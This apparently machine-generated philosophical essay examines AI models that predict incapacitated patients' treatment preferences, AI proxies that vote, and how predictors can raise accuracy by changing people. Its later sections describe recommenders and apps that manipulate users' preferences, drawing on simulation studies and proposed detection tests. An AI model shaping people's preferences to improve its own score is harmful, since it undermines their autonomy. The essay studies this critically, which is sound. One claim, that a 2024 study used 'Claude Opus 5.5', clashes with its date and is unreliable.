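*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts with an emergency patient who arrives unconscious and needs a blood transfusion, which normally requires consent. Giving it seems permissible because she would have consented if she had been awake. But consent is a power that people have to exercise, and she hasn't exercised it. Similarly, a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal, and water that would have been there doesn't relieve anyone's thirst.

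Hypothetical consent can also seem superfluous. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to go on living, then her wish to live appears to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch answers with the example of a Christian Scientist who would refuse a transfusion on religious grounds. The doctor doesn't share the religion and needn't think it provides any reason to refuse. If the patient were a Jehovah's Witness, the doctor would have the same reason to hold back. So the doctor's reason is that the patient would refuse out of a deep commitment, whatever its content. In the same way, Ana's doctors could take her predicted refusal seriously without agreeing that life without conversation is not worth prolonging.

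Enoch then distinguishes two concerns that people may mean by autonomy. Non-alienation means that a person's life fits her deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the last say. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but if he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because how much salt he eats is for him to decide. Enoch holds that hypothetical consent can address the concern about non-alienation but not the one about sovereignty.

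On this account, Annoni is partly right, and so are Earp and colleagues. No prediction can give Ana the last say after her stroke, but her doctors can still avoid treating her in ways that violate what she cared about most, and an accurate model may help them do so. The account also implies that a prediction matters only if it concerns a deep commitment. If a model correctly predicted which of two equally good antibiotics Ana would have picked, her doctors would have almost no reason to choose that one.

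The harder case is a Christian Scientist who is as devout as the first but would have weakened and asked for the transfusion if he had been awake. His commitment supports withholding the blood, but his hypothetical choice supports giving it. Enoch finds it unclear which should take priority, and suggests that both may count. Earp and colleagues' rule that a patient's deeper values come first seemed right for the patient terrified of needles, but here it leads doctors to let a man die even though he would have asked them to save him.

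### Extension, evidence and authority

Wilkinson and colleagues split substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. A model can help only with the question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a distinction for the people who rate AI outputs during training that also helps clarify what kind of reason the model's answer gives anyone.

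These raters may be extending the company's own standards to cases its staff have no time to judge, in which case the company can overrule any rating it disagrees with. They may instead be supplying evidence about whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive, and the company would be irrational to ignore good evidence. They may also have authority, as a representative sample of the public might, so that who they are gives the company a reason to act even if it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

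A model of Ana could in principle have any of these roles:

| Role | What gives its output weight | Who may set the output aside |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It applies Ana's own standards to new cases | Ana, whenever she disagrees |
| Evidence | Its record of being right | Anyone with better evidence |
| Authority | Something Ana did to give it standing | Only those whom her terms allow |

After the stroke, a model that Ana never appointed can only be evidence of her preferences. It isn't Ana, so it doesn't have her authority to decide. Developers already assume this when they test predictors against people's own answers and count any mismatch as the predictor's error.

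Coyne warns that a company may describe its raters as independent when they are carrying out its wishes, so that the raters appear responsible for harm the company is responsible for. A hospital could do something similar with Ana. In the earlier example, the model's prediction depended on how much weight its developers gave her older emails. If the hospital told her sister "this is what Ana decided", it would be crediting Ana with a decision that depended a good deal on that weighting.

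### When the model predicts one thing and Ana says another

Suppose Ana is still 70, competent and well informed. A model trained on her emails predicts that she wants intensive treatment, but she tells her doctor that she wants comfort care.

Earp and colleagues follow Ana, as does everyone who thinks an actual choice settles the matter. It is harder to justify this if the doctors' only duty is to satisfy her preferences, and her words are one way among others of finding out what they are. Suppose that what she says matches her settled preference 90% of the time, the model's prediction matches it 95% of the time, and the two go wrong independently. The doctors otherwise think that each option is equally likely to be the one she prefers. When the model and Ana disagree, the chance that the model is right is

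$$\frac{0.95\times 0.10}{0.95\times 0.10+0.05\times 0.90}=\frac{0.095}{0.14}\approx 0.68$$

Doctors who treat her words purely as evidence should therefore give her the treatment she has just refused. They could ask her again first, and if she repeats her answer, the chance that she is right rises to about 81%, assuming that one slip doesn't make another more likely. So a doctor who asks again would often end up following Ana anyway. But if she slipped because she was frightened, she may well be frightened the second time too, and her repeated answer would then be weaker evidence. Ana would also have to keep repeating herself until her answers outweighed a machine's prediction, even though most people think that her first clear refusal should have been enough.

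Segers raises this worry in *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023). He is responding to a defence of predictors that assumes relatives have a biased view of what patients want. He argues that such reasoning reopens the question of whether doctors may override considered preferences, possibly even those of competent patients, though he doesn't recommend overruling anyone. The assumption is hard to confine to relatives, since people have biased views of themselves as well.

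The danger is greater if developers design the model to predict what fits a patient's deeper values. Ana can prove a prediction of what she will say wrong by saying something else, but her disagreement doesn't refute a prediction of what fits her deeper values, and a doctor can always suppose that she is speaking out of fear. Earp and colleagues avoid this by giving a competent patient's current choice priority over the predictor. This principle concerns who decides, so no result about accuracy could establish or overturn it. By accepting it, they concede that Ana's choice can do something that a prediction of it can't.

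Ana's doctor could still use the mismatch as a reason to ask more questions. Ana may have misunderstood the odds, her nephew may have pressured her again, or she may have changed her mind since she wrote most of those emails. But the doctor shouldn't treat the mismatch itself as a sign that she has lost the capacity to decide, because she would then have the right to decide only if she chose what the model predicted.

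### Deciding and predicting

Ana might want to consult the model herself. She would most likely be asking whether to refuse a ventilator, and the philosopher Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), gives a reason why the model could not answer that. People can find out what they want by looking at evidence about themselves, as an observer would, or they can consider the options and make up their minds. If Ana reads that she will probably refuse, she has learned something about herself. To decide whether to refuse, she needs to think about ventilators, her heart and her friends, and her own record is mostly irrelevant.

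Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit. When he sees the gambling table again, his resolution strikes him as one more fact about his psychology, and he realises that it can't stop him from gambling unless he still stands by it. If he only asks how likely the resolution is to last, he is predicting his behaviour when he ought to be deciding what to do.

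A gambler who knows his record is wise to stay out of casinos. If Ana knows that she panics at night, she can ask her doctor to leave important questions until the morning. Moran needn't object to either, because each person considers a forecast and then makes the decision themselves.

After the stroke, nobody can make up Ana's mind for her. Her sister can predict what Ana would have concluded, or make her own decision about what to do for Ana, but in neither case does Ana decide. Moran's contrast therefore supports Annoni's claim that substituted judgment is not self-determination. The contrast leaves open whether the conclusion Ana would have reached gives her sister a reason to act on it.

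### Appointing a model in advance

While she was well, Ana could have given the model some authority. At 70 she could have signed a document asking her doctors to follow its predictions about ventilation if she could no longer decide. She could have limited the model to emails she wrote after a certain date, required it to be at least 80% confident, and let her sister veto the result. Doctors who followed the model would then be carrying out Ana's instruction. People already appoint relatives to decide for them, and a relative's decision binds the doctors because of the appointment, even if he is bad at guessing what the patient would want.

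Permission to read Ana's emails would not make the model her chosen representative. Earp and colleagues would let a surrogate give that permission for patients who never did. But even if Ana's sister can give it, she can't make Ana's choice of representative for her. Nor could the hospital argue that Ana would have appointed the model if anyone had asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Ana might feel the same about her emails.

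It is also doubtful whether Ana could know what she was agreeing to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that consent to an AI system that makes political decisions for people may not be informed, because people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand. Ana doesn't understand how her sister's brain works either, but she has watched her sister make decisions for sixty years and can argue with her about them.

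Trying out the model would give Ana some of that knowledge. Earp and colleagues describe a proposal by Ballantyne and Style in which a predictor fills in a draft directive for the person to correct and approve. If Ana read the model's answers to 40 scenarios, changed six and signed the result, all 40 would be her own decisions, and it would hardly matter that a model wrote the first draft. Funer and Hempeler also favour this use, although they warn that such tools may nudge people towards particular choices. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that Ana might approve some answers she would never have given, so she should write down her own answers to a few scenarios before seeing the model's.

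Her doctors may still face a forty-first scenario, which she never considered. The model's only authority there would come from her general appointment, and that appointment can become uncertain. If the company replaced the software two years after she signed, and the new version made different predictions, it would be unclear which version she had appointed. Revoking the appointment may be difficult too. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a planned study in which AI agents trade solar power for people in a simulated market, participants can edit or delete their agent's description at any time. Ana could do this until her stroke. If she afterwards pulled the mask off whenever a nurse fitted it, her doctors would need to know whether that revoked the appointment, which she could have specified in the document.

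### Bots that vote

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a much broader appointment. Every citizen would have an AI agent, trained to reflect her political views and ethical intuitions, that would vote for her on every bill. Lavi argues that this would make direct democracy possible even though nobody has time to form an opinion on each bill.

Voting is a clear example of a performative act. An election official who adds votes for people who stayed at home has rigged the election, even if every vote matches what the person would have chosen. Citizens who had appointed bots to vote for them could not complain of fraud. But Lavi's own argument implies that on most bills they would have no opinion for the bot to report. The bot would be extending their views to new cases, so it should give way whenever its owner disagrees. With 200 bills a year, a bot that was right 95% of the time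 would cast ten votes that its owner would reject, and she would have to study the bills to find out which ones.

Small errors could also change the result. Suppose 49% of citizens would support a bill, and the bots mistake one opponent in 20 for a supporter but never make the opposite mistake. The bots are right about more than 97% of citizens, yet the bill passes with 51.55% of the vote. Voters also make mistakes, but a vote that someone casts by mistake is still her own.

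*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of people would approve of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. But approving of such a system is different from appointing a bot as one's representative, and a majority's approval would not make a bot the representative of someone who had never agreed to one.

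*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a more modest kind of proxy. It asked 746 people to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, being interviewed by an agent that then spoke for them in such a discussion, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. People rated the discussion they joined themselves highest and the single system lowest. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the two, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Most people still preferred to take part themselves. These results measure how people felt about the process, so they can't show whether the agents had any right to speak for them, but they suggest that people care about more than having their views stated.

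In a separate experiment with simulated citizens, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence over the budget when told to write longer messages or cooperate less. Their influence also depended on the underlying language model. Two citizens with the same preferences and equally accurate agents could therefore have unequal influence, which one person, one vote rules out. Lavi's bots would avoid this if they only voted, but not if they also negotiated over the bills.

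The human participants also changed their views more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. Some of those who left the discussion to their agents would presumably have wanted a different budget by the end if they had taken part.

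## What predictive accuracy shows, and how a predictor can raise it by changing people

Published accuracy figures are easy to misread, though people debating whether Ana's doctors should follow a model often assume that it is accurate. Even if a model predicts every choice correctly, we may still not know what a person prefers. A model can also become more accurate by changing the people whose preferences it predicts.

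### How often relatives and models are right

Researchers usually ask people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, then ask each person's relative to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* draws on a review of 16 such studies, in which 2,595 surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and doctors did worse than both. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies about dementia and similar conditions, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

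One small study in the dementia review found that surrogates were considerably more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand. But the wider evidence in *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If Ana once talked to her sister about ventilators, her sister may now be more willing to guess what Ana would want, but no more likely to be right.

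A very crude rule predicts patients' treatment preferences as accurately as their relatives do. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made* tested one that predicts everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and nobody wants it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both scores are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than most, so comparing scores from different sets of questions can be misleading.

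Starke and his co-authors made a fairer comparison when they tested the prototype they described in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second added what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added more personal information. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. That score would mean much more if half the participants wanted resuscitation than if 70% did, because in the second case a program could match it by always answering yes.

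### When one answer fits most people

In an American survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no hope of recovery. A program that always predicted refusal would be right 75% of the time on that question, compared with 68% for the typical relative. But it would be wrong about everyone who wanted treatment.

Relatives can fall below this baseline without anyone noticing, because their accuracy can look respectable on its own. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on a study of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, who were asked about treatment for a stroke. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. For three of the four scenarios, the counts let us compare the surrogates with a program that always predicts the more popular choice.

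| Choice in the scenario | Surrogates right | Always predicting the popular choice | Patients with the less popular preference whom surrogates got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| The drug or a clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

A statistic called kappa corrects for this in the same way as the measure of model stability in the kidney study. In the top row, so many patients and surrogates chose the drug that they would agree about 95.1% of the time by chance:

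$$\kappa=\frac{0.96-0.951}{1-0.951}\approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the fourth scenario, which concerned a different kind of trial, kappa was −0.02.

A doctor who wants to use a predictor should therefore ask how often it is right about people who would accept treatment, and separately about people who would refuse. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Ana's doctors can take her off a ventilator she would have refused, but if they withhold one she would have wanted, she may die.

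### What 85% means

Many people change some of their answers when researchers ask them the same questions again. Researchers often allow for this by dividing a model's accuracy by the rate at which people agree with themselves. If a model gets 68% of a person's answers right, and she repeats 80% of her own answers two weeks later, its normalised accuracy is

$$\frac{0.68}{0.80}=0.85$$

The model is still wrong about 32 answers in every 100.

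In the best-known study of simulated individuals, Joon Sung Park and his co-authors interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. An early version of the study reported that the model reproduced people's survey answers at 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, points out that this score was normalised, meaning that it measured the model's accuracy relative to people's own consistency after two weeks. Readers can easily miss this, as Earp and colleagues do when they describe the figure as an accuracy of about 85% that approaches people's own consistency.

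A normalised score of 100% isn't always the highest possible. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to any yes-or-no question with probability *p*, independently each time. She agrees with herself when she gives her usual answer both times or departs from it both times:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.80\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.89$$

A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 89% of the time, for a normalised score of 111%. But suppose she answers 60% of the questions the same way every time and the rest at random. She would again repeat 80% of her answers, but no model could be right more than 80% of the time. So her consistency alone doesn't show how much a model could improve.

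The revised study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reports raw scores for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and similar subjects. The study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations.

| How the prediction was made | Answers right | Divided by people's own consistency |
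|---|---|---|
| Always picking the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always picking the most common answer requires no knowledge of any individual and gets a normalised score of 75%. The interview raises the score to 87%, about halfway from that baseline to people's own consistency. This is a substantial improvement, but it looks larger when the 87% is given without the baseline.

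### Twins that hardly resemble their owners

A digital twin is a model that uses one person's answers to predict how that person will answer new questions. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 has more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its twins were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers, but that they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

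A larger test found little benefit from giving a model more than basic demographic facts about a person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer, so a guess of 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The full twins averaged 0.748, which was not significantly better than the 0.746 averaged by a model that had only 14 demographic facts about each person. A model with no personal information averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so the full twins beat them by only about 0.12.

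Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic model. The earlier version of the interview study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across each person's answers rather than across people. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting what most people like and dislike. Ana's doctors need to know how she differs from other patients, so the correlation across people is more useful to them.

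The tests used different questions and scoring, and Park's group used a newer language model, so the results don't directly contradict each other. One possible explanation for the gap is how closely the personal data related to the questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that repeated the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. In games with real money, the interviews didn't improve predictions of people's choices, and no simulation predicted those choices more closely than guessing the average.

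*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that giving an ordinary chat model a persona to imitate did not improve its predictions of individuals on a benchmark called Psych-201.

If this explanation is right, an email in which Ana discusses being unable to speak should help a model much more than a hundred emails about sailing. The result from the games is also a reason for caution about how well her words predict a choice with real consequences. None of these twin studies tested ventilator decisions, and accuracy over two weeks is weak evidence of accuracy for someone who changes over ten years.

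### Many preferences can explain the same choices

Even if future developers overcame all these problems and built a model that correctly predicted everything Ana would do in any situation, they couldn't deduce her preferences from those predictions alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for a simple model of behaviour.

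They describe a person with two components. A reward function *R* scores what happens, and a planner *p* turns those scores into actions. The planner includes all her habits, biases and skill at reasoning. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer who knows a person's policy π perfectly still has to work out two unknowns, the person's reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour, because one can define a planner that produces π no matter what the person wants.

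Ana's refusal of a ventilator could have any of these explanations, with made-up scores:

| Score for the ventilator | Score for comfort care | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | She picks the option with the higher score |
| 60 | 40 | She picks the higher score, except that fear keeps her off ventilators |
| −20 | −40 | She picks the option with the lower score |
| 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and acts from fixed habits |

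The bottom two rows are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude them by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Any program that explains everything Ana does has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and it takes very little more code to add that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. A sensible explanation needs more code because it has to separate her values from her mistakes and describe each bias in detail. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

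If we reverse every score and make the planner aim for low scores, the program still predicts the same actions for Ana and is only a few symbols longer. So simplicity can't even show whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones. But an opponent who wants to use simplicity to pick out the sensible explanation needs some reason to think it is the shortest.

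### Why the missing assumptions are normative

The same action can fit opposite desires. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and stays in while her opponent Bob bets with great confidence. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

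Most observers would find out whether Alice wants the money by watching her in other games, especially one where she knew Bob's cards. If she stayed in only when she was going to win, they would conclude that she does. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that Alice usually acts in ways that get her what she wants. Her words are also behaviour, so treating them as evidence means assuming that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

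Several assumptions would narrow down Ana's preferences. If we assume that she always chooses what she prefers, her refusal shows that she prefers comfort care. We could instead assume that she mostly chooses what she prefers but sometimes slips, or that certain influences, such as panic, count as errors. We could also rely on most people's judgments about when someone is acting against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

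They call these assumptions normative because they specify which parts of a person's behaviour to treat as mistakes. Suppose two doctors make the same predictions about everything Ana would do, including how fear would affect her, but one says her fear of dependence expresses her values and the other says it prevents her from acting on them. No further observation of her behaviour can show which doctor is right.

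Asking Ana which of her fears are mistakes would help but would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values vary with the order in which questions are asked. The doctors would also have to assume that Ana's judgment about her fear is more reliable than the fear itself.

Earp and colleagues want a patient preference predictor to disregard a patient's terror of needles, but developers can't learn from choices alone that the terror is a mistake. This is a problem for a defender of these predictors who replies that doctors need to know only what Ana would choose.

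### Predictions that make themselves true

Behaviour is even harder to interpret when the predictor has influenced it. If Ana buys something after seeing a manipulative advert, she may have formed a new preference for the product, or the advert may have led her to act against a preference that hasn't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their framework can represent both explanations, but the purchase isn't enough to tell which is correct.

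Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that affects the outcome it is about. For example, a fund's published forecast that a share will fall can lead investors to sell it, which lowers its price. An app that predicts Ana will like a certain kind of story may show her more of those stories, and she may come to like them because they are familiar.

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann applies this idea to human values. She borrows a distinction between two ways of improving a prediction. In ex-ante optimisation, a firm learns all it can from past data about what people will do anyway. In ex-post optimisation, the firm also steers what people do, so it can in effect choose a future and then predict it. She combines this distinction with performative power, a measure of how far a firm can change the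 behaviour of the people who use its system.

One of her examples of an illegitimate change is an AI assistant that narrows someone's taste in food until he always asks for a burger and fries. The assistant can get better at predicting what he wants for dinner while he loses his interest in trying new dishes, without anyone intending it.

Suppose 1,000 people use a care-planning app, of whom 700 want comfort care and 300 want intensive treatment. The app predicts comfort care for everyone, so it is correct for 70% of them. It then starts showing its prediction as a suggestion, and after a few months 200 of the 300 have come to prefer comfort care. The app is now correct for 90% of users, although it still makes the same prediction for everyone. A better model could reach the same accuracy without changing anyone's preferences.

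| | Want comfort care | Want treatment | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original app | 700 | 300 | 700 |
| A better model identifies 200 of those who want treatment | 700 | 300 | 900 |
| The original app persuades 200 of those who want treatment | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Kappa would detect the app in the bottom row, because an app that always gives the same answer scores zero however many people agree with it. But it would miss an app that guessed that roughly half its users wanted comfort care and the rest wanted treatment, then persuaded some people in each group to want what it had guessed. Its users' preferences would remain as varied as before, and its kappa would rise along with its raw accuracy.

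A reply beneath Ammann's post objects that influence needn't make people more predictable. Most recommender systems are optimised only for the next click, and clickbait may get that click while making a person's later behaviour harder to predict. A system optimised for longer-term results might also do best by making someone's tastes erratic, as long as they became easier to satisfy. Ammann agreed that prediction alone doesn't explain the pressure towards uniformity, and added that firms profit from predictable customers. So uniformity can be a sign of influence, but its absence doesn't rule out influence.

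### Recommenders that choose their audience

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated the incentive to change people. Each simulated user had a preference that could point in any direction, as on a compass, and valued items more the closer they were to that direction. At each of ten steps, a recommender offered a selection of items and the user chose one. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the available content to satisfy.

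In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users chose less randomly when their preferences pointed in certain directions. A recommender could satisfy such users more reliably, so it would gain by shifting users' preferences in those directions. One recommender tried to maximise engagement only at the next step, while another learned by trial and error to maximise it over the whole interaction. A third did the same as the second but was penalised for shifting users' preferences in ways the designers hadn't marked as safe.

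The researchers evaluated each recommender by scoring the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had offered items at random. Random offerings stand in for having no recommender.

| Preferences used for scoring | Next step only | Whole interaction | Whole interaction, with penalty |
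|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random suggestions | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement and drove users' preferences towards a single region. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The recommender that considered only the next step shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly, so removing long-term planning reduced the problem without solving it.

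The penalised recommender lost some engagement but did much better by the other two standards, partly because its training rewarded it for meeting them. The comparison mainly shows how much engagement it had to lose to do so. Neither standard is always the right one, as the case of Derek the reluctant poet showed.

Carroll and colleagues show that ordinary training for engagement can produce a manipulative strategy if one is available. They used simulated users and deliberately created a situation in which manipulation increased engagement. They don't claim to have measured how much real recommenders manipulate people.

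The researchers also tried to predict these changes before anyone used a new recommender. A model trained on 7,500 past interactions estimated how users' preferences would evolve. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, scoring it at 1.28 by users' initial preferences when the true value was −0.08. The method also requires an assumption about how clicks depend on preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that observing more clicks can't fully justify such an assumption. In a simulation, the designers know the true preferences and can check the assumption against them.

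### The doctor with an accuracy score

Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* applies the problem to medicine. When a model's prediction is wrong, changing either the model or the world can fix the error. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. A weather model that could make it rain would score as well for causing the rain as for forecasting it. Weather models can't affect the weather, but a preference predictor's output can influence a patient who reads it.

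Sharadin imagines a doctor whose model predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The treatments are equally effective, and the patient says she wants surgery. To protect the model's accuracy score, the doctor urges her to look at gruesome photographs and statistics on surgical deaths. Sharadin thinks this is clearly wrong. Doctors may sometimes try to change a patient's mind to save her life, but improving an accuracy score is not a comparable justification.

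Sharadin objects to shaping patients' preferences as a means of improving accuracy, not to every effect a predictor has on them. Any predictor that doctors use will probably have some effect, because simply telling people that they want something may make them want it a little more. A hospital can avoid giving its doctors a reason to shape preferences by not rewarding them for the model's score. For machine-learning models, however, Sharadin says that researchers have no way of proving that such an incentive is absent. He concludes that ethics boards should block experiments with patients until researchers provide some assurance that it is.

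This conclusion seems too broad. If developers train a model on existing survey answers, the model can't change those answers, and its score improves only if its predictions do. The Swiss prototype used survey data in this way. The model also can't influence Ana's preferences before the stroke if nobody consults it until afterwards. Researchers could safely run many tests in which no patient, relative or doctor sees the predictions.

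The problem gets worse when people see the output and developers use their responses to improve the model. Suppose a hospital tries two versions of a program that drafts advance directives. When patients don't see the draft, version A matches 75% of their answers and version B matches 70%. When they see the draft before answering, A matches 78% and B matches 85%, because B's wording is more persuasive. A hospital that keeps whichever version patients correct least will keep B. Repeated selection of this kind would favour persuasive wording, even if the program wasn't designed to persuade and nobody at the hospital wanted it to.

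### Testing whether a model understands or shapes

To distinguish predicting people's preferences from shaping them, developers have to find out what people would have preferred without the predictor's influence. They could record and seal the model's predictions, then randomly choose which participants see theirs before stating their preferences. Accuracy among those who don't see a prediction measures how well the model predicts people's preferences without that influence. If the two groups end up with different preferences, showing the predictions had an effect.

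A third group could see predictions chosen by a coin toss but presented as the model's. Suppose there are two options, and the real model's predictions match 70% of answers when sealed and 90% when displayed. Coin-toss predictions match 50% when sealed and 65% when displayed. Displaying the random predictions has then changed the answers of 15 of the 50 people in every hundred who would have disagreed with them, or 30%. If suggestion alone had the same effect on the 30 in every hundred who would have disagreed with the real model, it would account for 9 of the 20 percentage points that the model gains when its predictions are displayed.

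The other 11 points are harder to interpret. Some people may have thought about the prediction and recognised something they had overlooked about themselves. Others may have been undecided, and easier to push towards an option they already half wanted. The researchers would need to ask them why they changed. They could also use the withdrawal test by telling people that the prediction might be wrong and seeing whether they kept the new preference. They should use invented cases and explain the deception afterwards, since false feedback in the choice-blindness experiments could still affect people's answers a week later.

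A system can change a person's preferences before the test, even if its prediction is sealed. If an app spent two years moving Ana towards comfort care, its sealed prediction of "comfort care" could be correct because of that influence. Researchers should therefore include a comparison group that never uses the app, and assign people to the groups at random from the beginning, because people who choose to install a care-planning app may differ from those who don't. They should also record everyone's preferences at the start, so that they can detect a shared shift among the users even if the final predictions are excellent.

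For patients like Ana, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who, in hindsight, were close to losing capacity. Researchers could compare predictions based only on earlier records with what these people said shortly before they lost it and, if they recovered, with what they said afterwards. Sealing the predictions would keep the model from influencing the answers. The illness might still have changed what the survivors wanted, and patients who never recovered could not be interviewed afterwards.
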